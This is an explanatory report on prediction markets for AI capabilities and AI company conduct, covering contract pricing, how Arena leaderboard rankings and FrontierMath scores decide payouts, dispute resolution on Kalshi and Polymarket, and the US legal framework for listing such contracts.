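# Prediction markets on AI capabilities and lab conduct: legal structure, liquidity and manipulation

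## What these contracts are and where they trade

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events. A typical contract, which regulators call an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Most of the money is staked on sport, with cryptocurrency prices and elections a long way behind, but the exchanges also list contracts on artificial intelligence. A capability contract is an event contract on what AI systems can do, such as whether any model will reach a given score on a mathematics test or which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month. A lab conduct contract is an event contract on what an AI company does or has done to it, such as when it will release its next system, a lawsuit or a stock-market flotation.

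Economists hoped for markets like these long before anyone ran them at scale. An essay in Asterisk (2026) traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the price system gathers scattered, local and tacit knowledge better than any central planner. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that would use markets to assess whether policies deliver what their backers promise. Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars stated in 2007 that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Google, Microsoft and the CIA tried internal markets, but only on a small scale. AI looks like a good subject for prediction markets because knowledge about next year's models is scattered among engineers at rival companies, benchmark developers and investors, and much of it is never published.

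### What a contract costs and what it pays

Kalshi, a US exchange, lists contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given deadline that it has attained AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI as capable as a person in every area). In late January 2026, the contract that runs to the end of 2027 stood at 23%, according to a list of AI markets on Solflare, a crypto wallet whose users can trade such contracts. A Yes contract therefore cost about 23 cents. It pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement in time, a profit of 77 cents, and nothing otherwise. A No contract cost about 77 cents and pays $1 if the deadline passes without an announcement.

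Holders can sell the contract before the end of 2027. By April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed the same contract at 26%. Someone who had bought it in January could have sold it then for about three cents more, before fees, and kept the gain whatever OpenAI later did.

People read the price as a probability because of a simple expected-profit calculation. Suppose a trader puts the chance of the announcement at *p*. A Yes contract is worth *p* dollars to that trader on average and costs $0.23, so its expected profit is *p* − 0.23. A No contract costs $0.77, so its expected profit is (1 − *p*) − 0.77, or 0.23 − *p*. Traders who think the chance is above 23% therefore have a reason to buy Yes, and those who think it is lower have a reason to buy No. If demand for Yes exceeds demand for No at that price, the price rises until the two match.

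The price therefore settles where the money behind Yes and No balances. This is close to a collective estimate, but it is weighted by money, so a trader with $100,000 at stake moves it far more than a trader with $100. Kalshi requires full collateral, so each side puts up the most it could lose at the start. In the AGI example, the Yes buyer puts up 23 cents and the No buyer 77, and one of them will collect the whole dollar. This ensures that the loser pays, but the money sits idle, and UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays an article in Fortune, identifies the requirement as a possible limit on growth. It can also keep prices too high. If a contract trades at 3 cents with two years to run, a trader who considers it worthless can buy No for 97 cents and earn 3 cents over those two years. That is a poor return, so the price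 may stay at 3 cents even if hardly anyone believes the event will happen.

Traders deal with one another through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell a contract, each with its price and size. The percentage on a contract's page summarizes that list, sometimes roughly. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered eight outcomes shortly before Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. The page displayed 66% for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Since a Yes and a No together always pay $1, buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The best offer to sell Yes was therefore 68.3 cents, and the best offer to buy it was 62.7 cents. The displayed 66% was the midpoint, 65.5, rounded up.

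The 5.6-cent gap is the spread, which anyone who bought and immediately sold would lose. Elsewhere the same page gave the chance as 68%, which is the price to a buyer. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes cost $1.14 in total, although only one could pay out $1. The midpoints added up to about 101%.

Depth is how much someone can trade before the price moves by a given amount. In a shallow order book, a modest order can shift the displayed probability by several percentage points. Open interest is the number or value of unsettled contracts that traders hold. Volume counts every trade, so a contract that changes hands ten times adds ten to volume but only one to open interest.

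### Five kinds of AI contract

Contracts on leaderboard rank draw the most money. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that by 14 August 2026 traders had put $8.72 million through Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of the year. Prices implied a 66.2% chance for Claude, 14.5% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 9.4% for xAI's Grok. The contract defines "best" as first place on Arena (formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating stronger rivals. Kalshi and Polymarket also run monthly versions, and Kalshi runs weekly ones. Asterisk harshly criticises the weekly contracts, arguing that a week is too short a horizon to help anyone decide anything and that AI experts do not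 regard a popularity vote as a credible measure of quality.

Some leaderboard contracts rest on test scores instead. Kalshi has one on which company will lead the coding average of LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators periodically rewrite the questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. It settles on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese report from late August, Anthropic then led the table with 85.99 points and traders were bidding close to 60 cents on Anthropic. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance, a little less than the 36.7% they gave OpenAI. They gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would lead, in which case all nine listed contracts would pay nothing.

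A benchmark-threshold contract pays if any model reaches a set score by a deadline. One example is a market on whether a model will score at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The payout criterion is the sentence in the terms that states what must happen. The resolution source is the body whose statement decides the outcome, in this case the research group Epoch AI, with credible news reports as a supplement. Trading in this market has been very light for a question about one of the best-known tests of AI ability. In June 2026, Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*, a page on a site that tracks such trading, listed 189 traders, $58,279 of volume and $6,352 of liquidity, which is roughly the sum of the offers waiting in the order book.

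Release-date contracts usually come in a series with successive deadlines. In mid-August, Lance! reported that Kalshi's traders gave a 1% chance that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro before 16 August, 6% before 21 August and 27% before the end of the month. Subtracting one probability from the next gives the chance of a release between the two deadlines, here about 21% for the period from 21 August to the end of the month. Trading volume in that market was almost $490,000. It was about $1.9 million in another market, on when Anthropic would open its restricted model Mythos to the public, where traders gave a 17% chance of a release before 2027.

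The AGI contract is of a fourth kind, which pays out when a company announces something. Solflare's page listed it at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. OpenAI is both the subject of the contract and its resolution source. Yes holders would get nothing if OpenAI had a system that everyone else regarded as AGI but didn't announce it as such, and they would presumably be paid in full if it announced AGI prematurely.

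Legal and corporate events make up the rest. In January the Solflare list showed a 61% chance that the New York Times would win its lawsuit against OpenAI, on only $40,170 of trading. Some of these contracts appear within days of the event that prompts them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its new model Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, and the company withdrew the model until 1 July. A list beside Struct's *Will Zai have the best AI model* shows traders giving it a 58% chance of returning to US customers by 26 June and a 71% chance by 1 July, with $317,000 already traded on the July date.

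Anthropic's IPO drew much more betting. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* counted over a dozen Polymarket markets on it by 28 October, with $6 million bet on the timing alone, and reported that Kalshi customers were betting on which bank would lead the sale. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the German report *Anthropic Aktie* reported bets on the opening price to within $10 a share.

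### The venues

Kalshi, which opened in July 2021, is a designated contract market, an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. Polymarket, its main rival, runs a blockchain-based international platform that the CFTC does not regulate, and in late 2025 it added a regulated platform, Polymarket US. The US platform's share of Polymarket's trading grew from 4% in January 2026 to 39% in July, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

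Brokers offer the exchanges' contracts to their own customers. Robinhood's *Top AI this week* (2026) offered a weekly Arena contract in May with Claude at 97 cents, and the small print lists KalshiEX and ForecastEX as the exchanges Robinhood uses. Manifold is a play-money site where users write the questions. Metaculus users submit probabilities, which the site combines into a crowd forecast, so it is not a market.

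The same headline question can have different answers on different venues. Traders bet on companies in Polymarket's monthly Arena market and on named models in Kalshi's. According to the monthly results in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Google won on Polymarket in October 2026, but none of the three models Kalshi listed finished first.

### How much money changes hands

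Pew Research Center counted $17.5 billion of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket combined in January 2026 and $53.0 billion in July. The football World Cup accounts for part of the increase, but the August total was still $47 billion. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports a far higher October figure from the investment firm a16z crypto, which may have counted more platforms. Pew's July breakdown is as follows, in millions of dollars.

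| Category | Kalshi | Polymarket | Share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 31,396 | 10,619 | 79% |
| Cryptocurrency | 6,101 | 1,154 | 14% |
| Politics | 169 | 727 | 2% |
| Other | 2,437 | 391 | 5% |

The pattern held into the autumn, with sports contracts and parlays (bets that combine several outcomes) making up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News. Even the US midterm elections brought the two platforms only $2.7 billion, according to a Pew figure cited in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

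AI has no separate line in the table and is presumably counted under "other". The Asterisk essay, whose data run to 8 March 2026, found $25 million of trading on which lab would have the top model on a given date. DeFi Rate, which takes its numbers from the exchanges' own data feeds, reports much higher volumes. Polymarket's monthly top-company markets traded $36.3 million in December 2025 alone, and about $202 million over the fifteen months to October 2026. Kalshi's monthly top-model markets traded about $12 million over the same fifteen months. The reason for the gap between the two sources is unclear, but the essay's hand-made criteria for sorting and filtering markets may have excluded some of these.

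On either count, the sums are tiny compared with other trading on the two platforms, and they have shrunk. Based on Pew's totals, the monthly top-model markets accounted for about $1 in every $570 traded on the two platforms in January 2026 and about $1 in every $5,300 in July. Their volume was down to about $4.3 million in October, and November's markets had drawn about $1.95 million by the 24th. These figures exclude the yearly contracts, which would not change them much.

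Trading volume also overstates how much thought goes into a question. Kalshi's figures count each contract at its $1 face value, so a purchase of 100 contracts at 3 cents adds $100 to the total although the buyer paid $3. Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january* shows $29.0 million of trading across 25 companies in Polymarket's January market on the top AI company. More than a quarter of that, about $7.5 million, was on Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that did not win.

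## How an AI event is turned into a yes-or-no contract

When an exchange lists a contract, it publishes a page or two of terms. These terms determine who gets paid, so a trader who reads only the headline on the trading screen can correctly predict the event it describes and still lose. Kalshi writes its terms as templates with blanks for a date, a model or a company, so one document can cover dozens of contracts. Traders call each filled-in version a strike.

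### A leaderboard contract, clause by clause

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* is a template for contracts on which model leads Arena. The named model must have the top rank in the leaderboard's "Rank (UB)" column at 10:00 AM Eastern Time on the named date. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena Score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier.

If a developer renames its model, the contract follows the new name. If Arena changes its rankings after the contract expires, for instance after finding rigged votes, the payout stands. Kalshi names LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, as the Source Agency. The leaderboard's web address appears only under "Instructions", which are not part of the binding terms. Each member has a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per strike. This is looser than a hard limit: above such a level, an exchange can ask traders to explain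 themselves or tell them to stop adding to their position.

### From votes to ranks

Arena gets its scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each AI model *i* has a score *R<sub>i</sub>*, and the chance that a voter prefers its answer to that of model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R<sub>j</sub>* − *R<sub>i</sub>*)/400)).

The fit finds the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A 400-point lead means voters prefer the leader ten times out of eleven. With a 100-point lead they prefer it 64% of the time, and with a 10-point lead only 51.4%, an edge too small for any individual user to notice. The scale comes from chess's Elo ratings, which is why Kalshi's terms often use the phrase "elo points". Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is set by convention.

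Arena estimates scores from a limited number of votes, so it gives each one a 95% confidence interval. The "UB" in "Rank (UB)" stands for upper bound. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its own upper bound. Suppose model A scores 1500 with an interval of 1495 to 1505, B scores 1496 with 1488 to 1504, and C scores 1480 with 1476 to 1484. No model's lower bound is above A's or B's upper bound, so A and B both rank first. Both of their lower bounds are above C's upper bound, so C ranks third.

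In TOPMODEL, Kalshi would pay the same people if this clause simply said "the model with the highest Arena Score". That model always has rank 1, because any model whose whole interval lay above it would have a higher score. The first tie-break then picks it from the top-ranked group.

Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a template for contracts on companies, pays if the company has the top-ranked model at the 10:00 AM check on any day before the deadline. Ties do not count, so a company can only win if its model's lower bound is above every other model's upper bound. In the example above, nobody would win. Kalshi excludes a tie with "another LLM" (large language model) and makes no exception for the company's own models. Under a literal reading of the rule, a lab whose two newest models shared first place would not win. This could easily happen, since labs often enter a standard and a longer-thinking version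 of the same model.

Polymarket instead picks the model with the highest number in the "Score" column of the overall text leaderboard at 12:00 PM Eastern Time, according to the rules in *Top AI model on April 24?* on Accrue, a site that lists such markets. It breaks ties by alphabetical order of model names, so a Claude model would beat a Gemini or GPT model with the same score. Polymarket checks the leaderboard two hours after Kalshi, so an update between 10:00 and noon could give the two exchanges different winners on the same day.

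The rules for 24 April also specify "style control on". Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, whether or not the content is better. With style control, Arena adds a term for this to the model:

log₁₀(odds that *i* beats *j*) = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R<sub>j</sub>*)/400 + *g* × (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*),

where *s* measures the length and formatting of an answer and *g* is how strongly voters reward them. Credit that would have gone to the model's score goes to its style instead. Suppose that model X wins 52% of its votes against model Y, which is worth a lead of about 14 points. If the fit puts 20 points of X's advantage down to longer and more heavily formatted answers, then Y leads by 6 points once style control is on. The votes are the same, and the winner is different.

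A week earlier, Polymarket had used the ranking with style control off. The rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* are otherwise almost identical, and traders there gave a version of Claude Opus 4.6 a 95.4% chance. Anyone who reused that forecast the following week would have been betting on a different ranking. TOPMODEL does not mention style control, so its outcome may depend on which view the leaderboard shows by default.

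The April 17 market had 25 outcomes, 12 of which had no trading. Most of those 12 were blanks with names like "Model C", which Polymarket can assign to models that join the leaderboard after trading begins, as it had already done with "Model A" for Muse Spark and "Model B" for GLM-5.1. The blanks reduce the risk that an unlisted model wins and every listed contract pays nothing, as happened to Kalshi's traders in October 2026. A displayed percentage can mean little, since each untraded blank stood at 50%.

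### Gaps and thresholds

Kalshi has also turned Arena scores into contracts on how far apart two labs are. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) set out the terms of a contract with the code OAIGOOGLE, on the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI model and the best Google model. It takes the highest Arena Score from each company and pays if the difference is above, below or between set numbers of points. (The filing puts the contract in the category "Political Decision", presumably a leftover from some other template.)

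Arena Scores measure voters' preferences, and a 40-point gap means that voters choose the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The bigger flaw is that the payout criterion does not specify whether the difference in scores has a sign. Kalshi may set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 10,000 points. If it were 10 and Google led by 30, the difference could be −30, which is below the threshold, or 30, which is above it, so two traders who agreed on every score could disagree about who had won.

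In Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, a contract pays if a model reaches a set score at any daily check before the deadline. Kalshi can write the contract to cover a single model, a whole company's models, any non-proprietary model or all the models from one country. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so if Arena raised every score by 20 points, a model could cross the threshold without having improved. A contract on the gap between models would be unaffected, because the gap would stay the same.

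### Contracts on what a lab releases or announces

"Release" is hard to define in a contract on a release date because AI companies often open a new model to testers first, then to some customers, then to everyone. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* pays if the lab has released the model "to the public" before the date. A closed beta (a trial for invited users) does not count, but a release to only some paying members does. The lab is the Source Agency, meaning the source used to settle the contract.

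A real launch can still fall between the two clarifications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in early September 2026, described it as "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. If a contract's deadline had fallen between the two rollouts, the outcome would have depended on whether those organizations were paid members or invited testers. MODELRELEASE also lacks TOPMODEL's clause on renaming. If a lab released the expected system under another name, holders of Yes would have to argue that it was the same model.

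The AGI contract has a bigger gap between its headline and its terms. Kalshi certified it on 5 January 2024 under a name that states the condition, *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (CFTC, 2024). Solflare offers a version to its customers under the headline "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", although it still pays only if OpenAI announces that it has.

In September 2026 OpenAI came close to announcing that it had created AGI, which tested the contract's wording. At a news conference on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. He added, "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treated this as a claim by the company, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*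 pointed out that OpenAI had made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

The rule fits the second reading better. Brockman hedged twice and predicted how people would later see the matter, which is not the same as announcing that OpenAI has attained AGI. But the rule does not specify what form an announcement must take or who may make it, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, was speaking at a company launch. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but the rule on Solflare's page does not refer to that definition, so OpenAI would not have to show that a model meets it.

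### The FrontierMath contract

On 12 November 2025, Polymarket opened a contract on whether an AI model would score 90% on FrontierMath, a test written by outsiders, with results reported by the research group Epoch AI. The rule, as Struct reproduces it, requires only that a leading model reach the threshold on the "FrontierMath Exam" before the year ends, Eastern Time. Although the outcome depends on a numerical score, the rule doesn't specify which problems count, in which version, or who has to run the test.

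The contract's rule does not mention tiers, although FrontierMath had four tiers of difficulty when the contract opened. According to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 with three tiers, ranging from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems to the exploratory research that a doctoral student might do early on. In July 2025, four months before the contract opened, Epoch AI added Tier 4, for which professors and postdoctoral researchers turned their own short research projects into problems that a computer can check.

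Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a base set of 295 problems (Tiers 1–3) and an expansion set of 43 (Tier 4). Epoch has published ten of the base problems and two of the expansion problems, and normally scores models only on the remaining 285 and 41. A score of 90% therefore requires 257 correct answers on Tiers 1–3, 37 on Tier 4, or 294 on both sets combined.

These readings led to different answers for months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's model scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch's own tests, both just short of the criterion. OpenAI's comparison table lists the Tier 4 score as 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems, while henry lists it as 90.2%, or 37 of 41. Whether Fable 5 had already met the criterion on a Tier 4 reading therefore depends on one problem.

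GPT-6 Astra then solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems (97.6%), including the only one that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. If the contract refers to Tier 4 alone, it should pay Yes. If it refers to all four tiers together, Astra would also need to solve at least 254 of the 285 easier problems (89.1%). A model that solved 40 Tier 4 problems but only matched Fable 5 on the others would score about 88.3% overall, and the contract would pay No. Astra may well have done better than Fable 5 on the easier tiers, but OpenAI's launch post gives a score only for Tier 4.

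Holders of Yes could reasonably argue that a Tier 4 score is enough, because Tier 4 is the hardest part, Epoch itself has called it saturated, and the rule requires only a score on FrontierMath. Holders of No could reasonably reply that a score on an expansion set of 43 problems is not a score on a benchmark of 338. The background text on Polymarket's page does not settle the question, because it cites the best score on Tiers 1–3 and then mentions the difficulty of Tier 4 as a source of uncertainty.

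A contract based on a benchmark may need to specify which version counts, because the problems can change. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and dropped another 12. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

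A faulty answer key lowers the highest possible score on a benchmark, because it marks some correct answers as wrong. If only a quarter of those 147 errors had this effect, even a perfect mathematician would have scored about 89.5% on the old version. The revision may therefore have let a strong model pass a threshold that was previously impossible to reach, even though neither the mathematics nor the models had changed. People who bought No in the winter had bet on a different test from the revised one.

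Epoch also corrects scores after publishing them. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. It regraded old answers to one, reran the stronger models on the other and adjusted the scores. Suppose a model stood at 89% on New Year's Eve and a correction in January lifted it to 91%. Kalshi's standard clause would exclude the correction because it came after expiration. Polymarket's rule doesn't address this case.

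Users of Manifold, the play-money site, anticipated part of this problem. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, only the original benchmark counts, even if Epoch adds new tiers or problems. This clearly excludes Tier 4 but is hard to apply to version 2, which consists largely of original problems with repaired statements or answers. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, a trader suggested using the original benchmark apart from small corrections, and another user relied on an error rate of around 5%. Version 2 corrected more than a third of the problems, so that rate was far too low and the corrections are hard to call small.

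The contract calls for "information from EpochAI", which could mean a test that Epoch ran or a score that Epoch repeated. The difference matters because OpenAI ran the test behind Astra's 97.6% itself, in its research environment or through its API, and it reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

The difference between scores can be large. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's team noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's own run of o3-mini gave 11%. The commenter did not know what produced the higher scores, but suggested extra computing power, tools or a majority vote over many attempts as possible explanations.

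Astra's results on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, show an even wider gap. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which wipes the model's reasoning after every move in a game, and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the higher score and describes the setup. A contract on "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have paid Yes or No depending on which setup counted, and the benchmark's operator would have backed either score.

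Polymarket drafted another FrontierMath contract more carefully. Struct's *Will any Anthropic Claude model score at least 40 on the FrontierMath* reproduces a rule that settles both the tester and the tier by naming Epoch's leaderboard and limiting the question to Tiers 1–3. The rule excludes studies that are not on the leaderboard, but it ends with the usual sentence allowing a consensus of credible reporting, so some of the excluded results could still count. It also does not mention versions, and Epoch replaced the benchmark 18 days before the contract's deadline of 30 June 2026. The replacement mattered most for traders near a threshold. Polymarket's *Anthropic Claude score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* at one point showed the 50% line priced at 54%, which is close to even odds.

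### Who decides when traders disagree

Kalshi decides the outcome of its own contracts. According to Astral Codex Ten's prediction-market column, *Mantic Monday*, a staff member with good judgment looks at the facts and the criteria. Under the templates, Kalshi may "at its sole discretion" open a Market Outcome Review before it pays out, and traders have no right to demand one. If nobody can establish the result on the expiration date, Kalshi may set the payouts itself.

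Kalshi tends to follow the letter of its terms. Its contract on the audience for the March 2025 Oscars was to settle when a major news source published the viewing figures. The New York Times published a number minutes after the ceremony, without marking it as preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first number. The same problem would arise if Epoch published a benchmark score and corrected it a day later.

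Polymarket relies on a system called UMA to settle contracts. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and others have a short time to challenge it. If the dispute persists, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote. They stake tokens on their votes, and the losing side forfeits some of its stake to the winners, so each voter has a reason to vote the way the others will. The correct answer is usually the obvious one for voters to agree on, and token holders also lose money if people stop trusting the system. But voters are rewarded for siding with the majority even when it is wrong.

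Astral Codex Ten describes a dispute over a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In February 2025 the two countries seemed to reach an agreement, but the token holders who vote on the outcome decided that it did not qualify, and it soon fell apart. In March a group of Yes holders tried again, arguing that the February agreement had counted after all. They chose a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few token holders were voting. Two minutes before the vote closed, an employee recommended No. Voters nearly always follow such recommendations, but this time they could not switch before the vote closed. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to Yes, apparently to avoid being on the losing side, and Yes won with 99% of the vote.

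The column identifies only this case as a real breakdown and describes the other disputes as honest disagreements over ambiguous rules. Those can be expensive too. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* describes traders fighting over whether an agreement with a 60-day ceasefire could be "permanent". The same article mentions a dispute over whether the company Strategy would sell any of its bitcoin before 31 May 2026, which is closer to a lab conduct contract because it concerns a company's actions. Token holders voted No over the objections of traders. Traders could not agree on whether a sale had happened, even though selling bitcoin is a much simpler act than breaking a safety commitment.

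A trader in the FrontierMath contract has to forecast both how well AI models will do at mathematics and how token holders will interpret the words "FrontierMath Exam". The price combines the two forecasts, and nobody can separate them from the price alone.

### Easy questions and useful ones

Drafters can remove most of this ambiguity by asking about something narrow. Anyone can check which model tops a leaderboard at 10:00 AM, so a dispute is unlikely. But the answer shows only which model leads a popularity vote at that moment, and Asterisk criticized the weekly contracts for this. Astral Codex Ten lists questions that important disagreements depend on, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether making models bigger will lead to AGI. Few of these are on the exchanges, because they take too long to settle, depend on some other event, or have no source that could settle them to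 everyone's satisfaction. The column relays a proposal to have language models write out every possible edge case, which would make rules longer and perhaps better but would not supply a source for facts that nobody publishes.

Contracts on lab conduct constantly run into this problem because the lab often holds the only evidence. An exchange that wanted a contract on whether a lab will break a safety commitment, or whether it will pause training a new model over a safety concern, could word it in several ways.

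| Possible wording | Who settles it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab breaches its safety commitments in 2027 | Exchange staff or token holders | The lab and its critics would disagree about almost any case |
| A court or regulator finds, by the end of 2027, that the lab breached them | Public records | A ruling may come years after the breach |
| The lab releases a model in 2027 without publishing the risk report that its policy requires by release day | The lab's website | A careless report counts as much as a thorough one |
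| The lab pauses a frontier training run in 2027 | Nobody outside the lab | Runs also stop for faults and repairs, out of public view |
| The lab announces in 2027 that it stopped a run for at least seven days because of a safety concern | The lab's announcements | A pause that the lab keeps quiet pays No |
| An outside evaluator with access to the lab reports such a pause in 2027 | The evaluator's publications | The lab may control what the evaluator can see and publish |

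For contracts on lab commitments, the missing-report wording is probably the best of these. It replaces a dispute about whether a lab has kept its word with the question of whether a document was online on a given day. It needs a definition of release, and Kalshi's distinction between a closed beta and a release to some paying members would be a fair start. It also covers only promises that involve a document, so a lab could publish every report on time and still break a promise about security or how much testing it does.

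A contract on an announced pause has the same defect as the AGI contract, except that a lab gains attention by claiming AGI and may prefer not to mention a pause. A regulator could not tell from a price of 5% alone whether traders expect no dangerous surprises, expect the lab to continue despite one, or expect it to pause without saying so.

A contract on whether a lab will release a model by a given date doesn't record why the lab missed the date. Live Science reported that safety concerns had forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. A contract on that release would have resolved to No, as it would have if OpenAI had run short of computing power or chosen a different name. An exchange could partly capture the reason by listing a second contract that pays only if the lab misses the date and publicly cites safety. Dividing that contract's price by the price of No on the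 first would estimate how likely the lab was to cite safety if it missed the date.

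## How a US exchange gets an AI contract listed

A US exchange can list a contract on AI without the CFTC's permission. It writes the terms, certifies to the CFTC that they comply with the law, and can open trading as early as the next business day. The legal requirements come mainly from the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal statute on derivatives. The contract must be a type the CFTC regulates, usually a swap. The exchange must be federally registered, and it may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. Under the Special Rule, the CFTC can also bar contracts on a few sensitive subjects, such as war and crime.

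On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a new regulation on how it will apply the Special Rule. The regulation takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a 2011 regulation remains in force.

### Is the contract a swap?

Under the Act, a swap includes any contract for a payment that depends on the occurrence of an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC relied on this wording in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the December regulation. It added that an exchange could also structure an event contract as a future.

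AI contracts clearly provide for a payment that depends on an event. It is less obvious that the event has the financial, economic or commercial consequence that the definition of a swap requires, but that consequence need only be "potential", which is a low bar. A new model from Google or Anthropic can move share prices and take customers from rivals, so a contract on its release date should easily qualify. A leaderboard rank has a weaker link to money, though labs advertise their ranks and some buyers consult them. A contract on whether a chatbot will solve tomorrow's newspaper crossword might not qualify. No court appears to have decided whether any AI contract is a swap, so these answers are inferences from the definition.

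The definition is so broad that, read literally, the Act would make ordinary sportsbooks illegal. A bet with a bookmaker on a football final is also a payment that depends on an event with economic consequences, and members of the public may trade swaps only on a registered exchange. In October 2026 the CFTC tried to fix this with a rule, effective on publication, that took licensed sportsbooks' wagers out of the definition, and it also proposed to write event contracts into the definition (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*).

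Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the October proposal as covering contracts on sports, politics and culture, without mentioning technology or company events. If the final wording also omits them, AI contracts will still rely on the Act's general definition, as they do today. The omission would hurt AI contracts only if a court treated the named subjects as a complete list.

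The Special Rule uses a related category, the excluded commodity. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, lists two conditions for an event to qualify: it must have a financial, commercial or economic consequence, and it must be beyond the control of the parties to the contract. OpenAI's release dates are beyond the control of two outsiders who trade on them, but not if OpenAI is one of the traders. An exchange certifies a contract before it knows who will trade it, so it can meet the second condition only by keeping out traders who control the outcome.

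Some contracts about a single company may be security-based swaps, which fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) have jointly asked for comments on the boundary between their jurisdictions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule*.

### Registration and self-certification

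An exchange that offers event contracts to the general public has to register with the CFTC as a designated contract market. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes this framework, which also governs exchanges for wheat futures. A registered exchange has to follow the core principles of the Commodity Exchange Act, including watching for abusive trading and enforcing the terms of its contracts. The CFTC first registered a prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004.

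Until 2000, exchanges also had to get the CFTC's approval for each new contract and show that it served an economic purpose, such as letting farmers protect themselves against falling prices. Congress dropped that requirement and let exchanges certify their own contracts, so Kalshi does not have to show that a contract on OpenAI's lead over Google serves an economic purpose.

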